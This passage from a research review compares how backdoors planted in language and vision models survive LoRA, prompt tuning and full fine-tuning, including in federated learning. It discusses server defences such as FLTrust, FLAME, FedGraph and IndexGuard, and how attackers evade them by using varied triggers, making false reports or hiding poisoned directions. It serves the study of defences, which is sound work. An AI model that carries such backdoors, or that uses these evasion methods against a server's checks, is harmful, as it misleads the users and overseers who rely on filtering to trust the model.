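| LLaMA | A fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA | Sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% | not tested |

Full fine-tuning left the weakest backdoor in every row. Its attack success rate averaged 43% over the nine rows, compared with 90% for LoRA and 96% for prompt tuning. Clean accuracy stayed between 89% and 96%, so a user who checked only that would not have noticed the backdoor.

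Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of trainable parameters. They point out that P-tuning v2 trains more parameters than v1 and removed more of the backdoor from RoBERTa. But v2 also acts at every layer, so the position of the parameters may matter as much as their number. The learning rate also affected the results.

These tests give the attacker an advantage, because the supplier knew roughly what the customer would use the model for and had already trained it on a similar task. A supplier who poisons a general-purpose model has to plant a backdoor that works for tasks the supplier cannot foresee.

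Head-only training may leave part of an inherited backdoor in the frozen layers. This apparently happened when Qin and colleagues trained new heads on top of a poisoned feature extractor.

### When full fine-tuning also fails

Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. When the attacker planted the backdoor using the same reviews that the customer later trained on, the fixed-sentence trigger in LLaMA still had an ASR of 99.67% after full fine-tuning, compared with 100% after LoRA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the new data resemble the data used to plant it. This makes sense, because clean examples produce little gradient if the model already classifies them correctly.

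That explanation does not cover every case. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen tested two triggers on the same three models and three tasks. One task was judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The attacker had planted the backdoor with film reviews, so the clean data for this task were very different from the poisoned data. Yet ASR after full fine-tuning was 98% to 100% for every model and trigger.

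In the 18 combinations, full fine-tuning brought ASR below 50% in eight and left it above 90% in another eight. LoRA never brought it below 84%. Full fine-tuning is therefore more effective against backdoors, but a user can't assume it has removed one. The film-review figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places, so they are probably the same results and not an independent replication.

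A supplier can also design a backdoor trigger to survive later training. Cui and colleagues did this for a scenario where the attacker neither controls nor can predict the user's fine-tuning, and their trigger often still worked after clean training of every parameter.

### Is freezing the cause?

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA keeps old backdoors mainly because its corrections are too weak. They analyse a linear classifier with poisoned weights $W$ and a LoRA correction $\Delta W$ that the user multiplies by $s$. The correct class wins on a triggered input once

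$$s > \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{cl}} - \rho_{\mathrm{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, which measure how strongly each matrix can act on an input. The other three terms are fractions of those maximum strengths:

- $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the lead that the poisoned weights give the attacker's class.
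- $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ is how strongly the correction favours the correct class on a clean input.
- $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is how much of that support the trigger can take away.

The result requires $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ to exceed $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$. It also requires $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ to be the largest lead the backdoor can have, although Luong and Chen say it is the smallest.

Suppose $W$ is 20 times as strong as $\Delta W$ and the backdoor's lead is 0.3. If the correction's support for the correct class is 0.5 and the trigger can lower it by 0.2, the threshold is $0.3/(0.5 - 0.2) \times 20 = 20$. If the support is 0.6 and the trigger cannot reduce it, the threshold falls to 10. The formula does not include the correction's rank, so in principle even a low-rank correction can overcome a backdoor.

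In their experiments, scaling up an ordinary LoRA correction after training had little effect at small multipliers, but larger ones sharply reduced ASR. At a multiplier of 128, clean accuracy also fell. Their method, RoRA, therefore changes the training as well. It randomly drops a tenth of the frozen weights during training so that LoRA has to learn more of the task itself, and it discourages LoRA from reusing the main directions of those weights. After training, it scales the correction up to match the strength of the original weights.

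For the "mn" trigger in LLaMA, RoRA reduced ASR on film reviews from 100% to 2.31%, while clean accuracy was 93.74%, about two points lower than with ordinary LoRA. RoRA was less dependable on the grammar task, and one RoBERTa backdoor kept an ASR of 74.90%. The results also depend on the settings, as ASR on film reviews was 54.13% when RoRA dropped 5% of LLaMA's weights instead of 10%. A user who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR and so cannot tell whether a setting has worked.

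RoRA can remove a backdoor while leaving the stored backbone frozen, so freezing the weights does not guarantee that a backdoor survives. But it does this by adding a correction as strong as those weights, which gives up much of the stability that makes freezing attractive. Training only the head cannot correct the backbone this way, because it does not change what the poisoned layers compute.

### Inherited backdoors in a federation

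No federated study appears to have repeated the comparison between full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes how an inherited backdoor could survive even when nothing is frozen. A server uses synthetic data from a compromised model to train a smaller model, which it sends to the clients as their starting point. Clean training by the clients should weaken the backdoor over time, but the starting model already suits their data, so training may converge in a few rounds, before the backdoor is gone.

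Some ways of combining models could also strengthen the backdoor again. In the scheme that *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) analyses, the server trains a new global model using the clients' models as teachers. Clean local training may weaken the backdoor on each client, but repeated exchange with the server progressively reinforces it.

Federated LoRA might weaken a backdoor in the frozen backbone even less than the single-party results suggest. Averaging cancels the parts of the clients' updates that disagree, which could leave a weaker correction. In Luong and Chen's formula, a weaker correction raises the threshold for overcoming the backdoor. Training for many rounds could have the opposite effect, so only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

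### Filtering inputs and checking the source

Zhao and colleagues propose a defence that uses the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. The defender copies the poisoned model and trains the copy, with a parameter-efficient method, on clean examples with random labels. The copy's predictions then have low confidence on ordinary inputs but high confidence on triggered ones, because the training has not removed the backdoor. The defender rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 70%.

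With RoBERTa and LLaMA, the filter cut ASR to below 0.3% for the "mn" and fixed-sentence triggers in the film-review tests shown above. It was weaker against sentence-structure triggers, which still succeeded 29% of the time on LLaMA with LoRA. On BERT, it also reduced clean accuracy by about six points for the fixed-sentence trigger. The filter would probably miss a backdoor that clients planted during training, because a copy made from the original weights would not contain that backdoor.

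A simpler response is to use a backbone from a checked source. If the weights are clean, freezing has no inherited backdoor to preserve. A digital signature can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data were clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a defender with a trusted copy for comparison can measure changes to the weights directly. Without one, a defender has to rely on less direct signs in the model's structure or behaviour.

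In a federation, each client also has to check that the server sent the right model. *MineGrad* (2026) points out that clients implicitly trust the model they receive, and shows that a tampered one can help a server recover clients' private training data from LoRA gradients. The same check should cover any ready-made adapter that the federation starts from. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to detect the backdoored ones using only their weights. It was almost perfectly accurate in most tests. The best repair method they tried lowered a backdoored model's ASR from 100% to 7.2%, with clean accuracy at 96.12%.

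Checking the source does nothing against fitted triggers. *BadPromptFL* and *ShadowFPT* both worked on ordinary CLIP models that no one had poisoned beforehand.

### Who is the attacker?

Whether full fine-tuning or a parameter-efficient method is safer depends on who plants the backdoor, and when.

| Source of the backdoor | Safer method on current evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with an ordinary trigger, for a short time | Usually parameter-efficient, with few trainable layers or a very low rank | The attackers leave before the model has fully learned the backdoor |
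| Clients with an ordinary trigger, for long enough to finish | Full fine-tuning, compared with LoRA | Later honest training overwrites more of the backdoor |
| Clients with a trigger fitted to the backbone | Unknown | No study has compared a frozen backbone with full fine-tuning |
| The supplier, before training | Often full fine-tuning | Clean training can change the poisoned weights |
| The server, after training | No clear difference | The server can change any weight before release |

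The last row rests on Zhu and colleagues, whose LoRA results varied by model.

A federation that worries about both its supplier and its clients could train in two stages. A trusted party would first fine-tune the whole model on clean data, to weaken any backdoor the supplier had planted, and then freeze the backbone before the clients take part. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained their sketch classifier in this order, but they did so for accuracy and had no reason to distrust their backbone. The trusted party would need enough clean data, which many federations lack. Full fine-tuning also left some backdoors almost intact, and freezing the backbone afterwards would prevent the clients' honest training from weakening them.

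## Are malicious updates easier to catch when they are small?

Small updates may be easier to filter, but no direct test confirms it. In two experiments where clients uploaded only a classifier head or a few prompt vectors, established defences greatly weakened the backdoor. These defences often failed on LoRA updates with millions of parameters. But newer defences caught most malicious clients in LoRA experiments, so the choice of defence also matters.

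### How a server can filter updates

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$ by replacing $\Delta_k$ with

$$\Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

A malicious update of ordinary length passes unchanged.

Similarity-based filtering compares the directions of clients' updates, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The server then removes or downweights clients whose updates differ from the rest, or groups of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike.

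A server with some clean data can also train the current model on it to produce a trusted reference update. The server then gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

Researchers disagree about whether small updates make it easier for the server to detect malicious clients. Chen and colleagues say that even a LoRA update has too many parameters for most defences to separate malicious clients from honest ones. Dogani and colleagues argue that small adapters let an attacker do a lot of damage while giving the server only a weak signal.

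How easily a malicious update can be caught depends on how large the backdoor's part of the update is compared with the ordinary variation between clients. Having more parameters does not in itself make detection harder. The cosine similarity of two unrelated random vectors of length $d$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.009 for 12,810 parameters and 0.0002 for 16.8 million, so chance similarity becomes rarer as the number of parameters grows.

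Suppose two malicious updates each have a component of length 1 in a shared backdoor direction, plus unrelated variation of length 5. Their cosine similarity is $1/(1 + 25)$, or about 0.04. If freezing cuts the variation to 1 and leaves the backdoor component unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.5 and the updates become easy to spot. If freezing shrinks both by a factor of five, the similarity stays at 0.04. Freezing therefore helps detection only if it removes a larger share of the ordinary variation than of the backdoor component.

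### A trusted reference for a small head

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a trusted-reference defence called FLTrust on their sketch classifier, in which clients trained only the 12,810 parameters of the head. The server kept 1,000 clean sketches from the earlier central training. In each round it trained a copy of the head on them to get a reference update $\Delta_0$, and gave each client a trust score:

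$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescaled every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averaged them in proportion to their scores:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k\, \tilde{\Delta}_k}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

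| Malicious clients | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.73% | 0.62% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.87% | 1.76% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.27% | 4.02% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| all 10 | 54.71% | 50.20% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust nearly eliminated the backdoor when three clients were malicious and greatly weakened it when five were. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy in a run without an attack. FLTrust also worked against label flipping. Three malicious clients that held 64% of the circles made the model label 12.6% of circles as donuts under FedAvg, but 0.8% under FLTrust.

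FLTrust never excluded a client, since all ten had positive scores in every round. With three attackers, honest clients scored 0.42 on average and malicious ones 0.22, which roughly halved the attackers' weight, from 34.3% to 18.2%. Perifanis and Pavlidis suggest that the rescaling also helped, because ASR fell by much more than half. But ASR does not rise in proportion to weight. Under FedAvg, an attacker with 9.8% of the weight achieved almost nothing, so the lower weight could account for much of the drop.

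When every client is malicious, the server has no clean update to weight more heavily. The malicious clients still scored 0.25 on average, because 80% of each client's data was clean and most of its update served the real task. If ten clients all score 0.25, each gets a tenth of the weight, as in a plain average. The server's own reference enters the average only when every score is zero, so it cannot offset the malicious updates here.

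The test favoured the defence because the server's clean sketches came from the same source as the test images and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. An attacker who did adapt could hide a backdoor in the part of its update perpendicular to the reference and still get an ordinary score. In an honest update with a score of 0.4, that part is 92% as long as the whole update. Even without adapting, five attackers slowly raised ASR from 3.00% to 4.02% over the last ten rounds.

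### Established filters on LoRA updates

Chen and colleagues tested two established defences, FLAME and FreqFed, in a federation of language models where four of the ten clients were malicious and each update had 16.8 million parameters. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. FreqFed converts each update into frequency components and uses these to filter clients. The table shows ASR averaged over the five triggers, with Chen and colleagues' own method, FedGraph, in the last column.

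| Model | Attacker's goal | FedAvg | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Insult the user | 68.1% | 73.8% | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | Insult the user | 33.9% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral | Insult the user | 23.8% | 17.2% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA | Refuse a harmless request | 61.3% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen | Refuse a harmless request | 56.1% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 2.0% |
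| Mistral | Refuse a harmless request | 31.9% | 26.2% | 29.5% | 0.9% |

FLAME and FreqFed barely helped, and on average they slightly increased the success rate of the insult attack on LLaMA. With the trigger "BadMagic", for example, the attack success rate was 70.71% under FedAvg, 77% with FLAME, 66% with FreqFed and 0% with FedGraph. All four methods received updates of the same size, so size alone did not make the malicious clients undetectable.

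Two other studies tested FLAME. *SABRE-FL* used it against a backdoor in federated prompt tuning on CLIP. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, used it in LoRA federations where malicious clients trained on harmful conversations to weaken the model's refusals. The server faces a similar filtering problem there, although this attack has no trigger and so is not a backdoor. The paper's safety score comes from pattern matching on the model's answers to harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model.

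| What clients uploaded | Malicious clients | Measure | FedAvg | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt vectors for CLIP | 25% | ASR on aircraft photographs | 93.9% | 16.4% |
| Rank-8 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | Safety score (90.8 without attackers) | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Rank-8 LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | Safety score (97.7 without attackers) | 60.8 | 77.9 |
| Rank-32 LoRA for LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 40% | ASR for insults | 68.1% | 73.8% |

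FLAME worked best on the smallest updates and worst on the largest. This is the best available evidence that size matters, but it is weak because the studies also differ in the model, the attack and the share of malicious clients. Such differences can have a large effect. In the two middle rows, the models are similar in size and the LoRA rank is the same, yet FLAME recovered nearly half of the lost safety on Qwen and almost none on Llama. Llama was less safe with FLAME than without it in the other three combinations of training data that Tao and colleagues tried.

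Simple defences can still fail when updates are small. In the prompt-tuning experiment, norm clipping lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on aircraft photographs only from 93.9% to 86.2%, and on pet photographs ASR was higher with clipping (22.5%) than without it (16.3%). In a plot, ShadowFPT's malicious prompts appeared close to the centre of the honest ones, which suggests that a small update can also be hard to tell from an honest one.

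### Attackers who agree too much

FedGraph works differently from a search for outliers. Chen and colleagues observed that malicious clients' updates resemble one another because the clients all train towards the same backdoor, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. FedGraph uses this in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
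2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network of links.
3. It looks for a cluster containing more than half of the clients and gives zero weight to any client outside it.

The server reduces 16.8 million parameters per client to three numbers without freezing any more of the model. Chen and colleagues report that the method classified 95.5% of clients correctly on average and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones. They write in their summary that the attack success rate consistently fell below 10%, but on LLaMA the refusal backdoor still worked 15% of the time with "Current year: 2024" and 18% with "Discussing OpenAI".

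Step 3 assumes that honest clients are the majority. The method also depends on attackers agreeing with each other more than honest clients do, which isn't always true. FoolsGold, which relies on a similar assumption, penalised honest clients in Arazzi and colleagues' experiments. A lone attacker should be harder to catch this way, since no other client shares its goal.

IndexGuard, which Dogani and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, also looks for agreement but uses much less information. It is meant for federations with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each client reports the positions of the $K$ LoRA parameters that changed most in the query and value matrices, without their values. The server measures the overlap between two clients' sets of positions, $S_i$ and $S_j$, as

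$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{K}$$

It then groups clients with high overlap and excludes a minority group if its members agree unusually closely.

The differences in overlap can be small. In one test with nine attackers among 30 clients, pairs of attackers shared 28% to 41% of their positions, pairs of honest clients 24% to 33%, and mixed pairs 20% to 29%. But the pattern was consistent enough for clustering. In the main tests, with six attackers among 30 clients and 5% of each attacker's data poisoned, IndexGuard classified 98.2% to 100% of clients correctly, while a server that flagged nobody would have been right about 80% of them.

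In full training runs, excluding the flagged clients kept the attack success rate low; without the defence, it reached about 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news stories, which Dogani and colleagues attribute to losing the excluded clients' data.

Attackers can avoid agreeing by using different triggers. When Dogani and colleagues mixed rare-word and sentence-structure triggers, accuracy fell to 90%, even with a version of IndexGuard adapted to mixed attacks. But using different triggers also weakened the attack. Three attackers among ten clients reached an ASR of nearly 99% by round nine with a shared trigger, but averaged only 33% by round ten with three different triggers.

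### Detectors trained in advance

Tao and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates instead of comparing clients with one another. The detector is a linear classifier that uses only the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first block. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported 3.41 million trainable parameters is consistent with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. In that case, the detector would use $4{,}096 \times 8 + 1{,}024 \times 8 = 40{,}960$ numbers, or 1.2% of the update.

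In the most effective version, each client also trains a second copy of the LoRA matrices, which the server uses only for detection. The server does not average this "shadow" copy, so its updates stay similar from round to round, while the main model's updates drift away from the detector's training examples. On Llama, the detector caught at least 99.3% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones. With 30% of clients malicious, the safety score was 91.9, about the same as without attackers. Multi-Krum, an older defence that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, scored 60.2.

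A real federation may not be able to meet the detector's requirements. The server needs examples of the attack in advance, and all clients must start from the same LoRA values that the server used when training the detector. Tao and colleagues also report that a detector trained for one model may work poorly on another.

*SABRE-FL* avoids some of these problems because its detector examines image features instead of updates. Clients send the server the features that CLIP's frozen image encoder produces from their training images. *SABRE-FL* trains the detector on clean and triggered versions of a separate set of photographs, and it still worked on five other datasets. In each round, the server excludes the clients with the most suspicious features. The number excluded depends on an assumed maximum number of attackers.

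| Dataset | ASR, no defence | FLAME | *SABRE-FL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

A frozen backbone helps with detection because every client uses the same encoder throughout training, not because the update is small. A trigger shifts the features the same way in every round, so the server can train its detector once. This approach reduces privacy, because clients must reveal features of their private images, which ordinary federated learning does not require.

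### Does the server inspect the update it will use?

*SABRE-FL*, IndexGuard and the shadow version of Safe-FedLLM share a weakness, which is that the server screens clients using something other than the updates it adds to the model. A malicious client controls its own software, so it could train the shadow copy on clean data, or send features of clean images, and still upload a poisoned update.

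Dogani and colleagues tested this kind of dishonesty. When attackers reported mostly innocent-looking positions, IndexGuard's score for ranking malicious clients above honest ones fell to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without a defense, the attack still reached an ASR of 55% after ten rounds. As the reports became more truthful, the backdoors grew stronger and detection improved, but IndexGuard caught every attacker only in the most truthful setting tested, where ASR reached 82%. Dogani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between hiding and attacking, but the reason for it is unclear, since a client can lie about the positions without changing its update.

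One proposal is for clients to prove cryptographically that their reports are correct. The prototype takes about four seconds per proof, but it has only 32 private inputs. Rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices of BERT, one of the smallest models in the same work, has 294,912 parameters. Even a correct report would not prove that the client had trained on clean data.

Tao and colleagues also tested a version that scores each client's actual LoRA update. On Llama, this worked nearly as well as scoring the shadow copy. On Qwen, its safety score ranged from 69.0 to 97.3 depending on the training data, while the shadow copy version always scored at least 97.3. Some of the best detection results may therefore depend on attackers not tampering with the shadow copy.

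FLTrust and FedGraph avoid this problem because they examine the uploaded updates. LoRA has another weakness that full fine-tuning does not. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* argues that a server checking and averaging the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ separately never checks their product, which is what changes the model.

### How much of this is due to freezing?

None of these five defence studies ran its defence on a fully fine-tuned version of the same model, so their results cannot show that freezing made malicious clients easier to catch. Vuillod and colleagues clipped updates under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they ran no comparison without clipping and did not test whether the server could identify the attackers.

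Freezing reduces the computation some defences need. FLTrust made a 50-round run of the sketch experiment take only 6.4% longer, because the server trained only the head, on features it had already computed. With full fine-tuning, the server would have to train the whole network in every round.

Freezing most layers also limits where an attacker can hide a backdoor. A server can inspect a small part of any update, as Tao and colleagues' detector does, but clients who train every parameter could put the backdoor in a part that the server ignores. In head-only training, the server can practically inspect everything that clients can change. LoRA protects less, because clients can change every block that has a correction attached.

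The sketch experiment suggests that freezing could also help a defence by slowing the backdoor's growth. The backdoor was already growing slowly under FedAvg, so FLTrust only had to slow it further to keep the attack weak after 50 rounds. A fully trainable network might learn the same trigger faster, leaving the defence less time. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to train part of the backbone in future work. Running FLTrust in those experiments, with the same clients and trigger, would show whether it still works when clients can train the backbone to detect the trigger.
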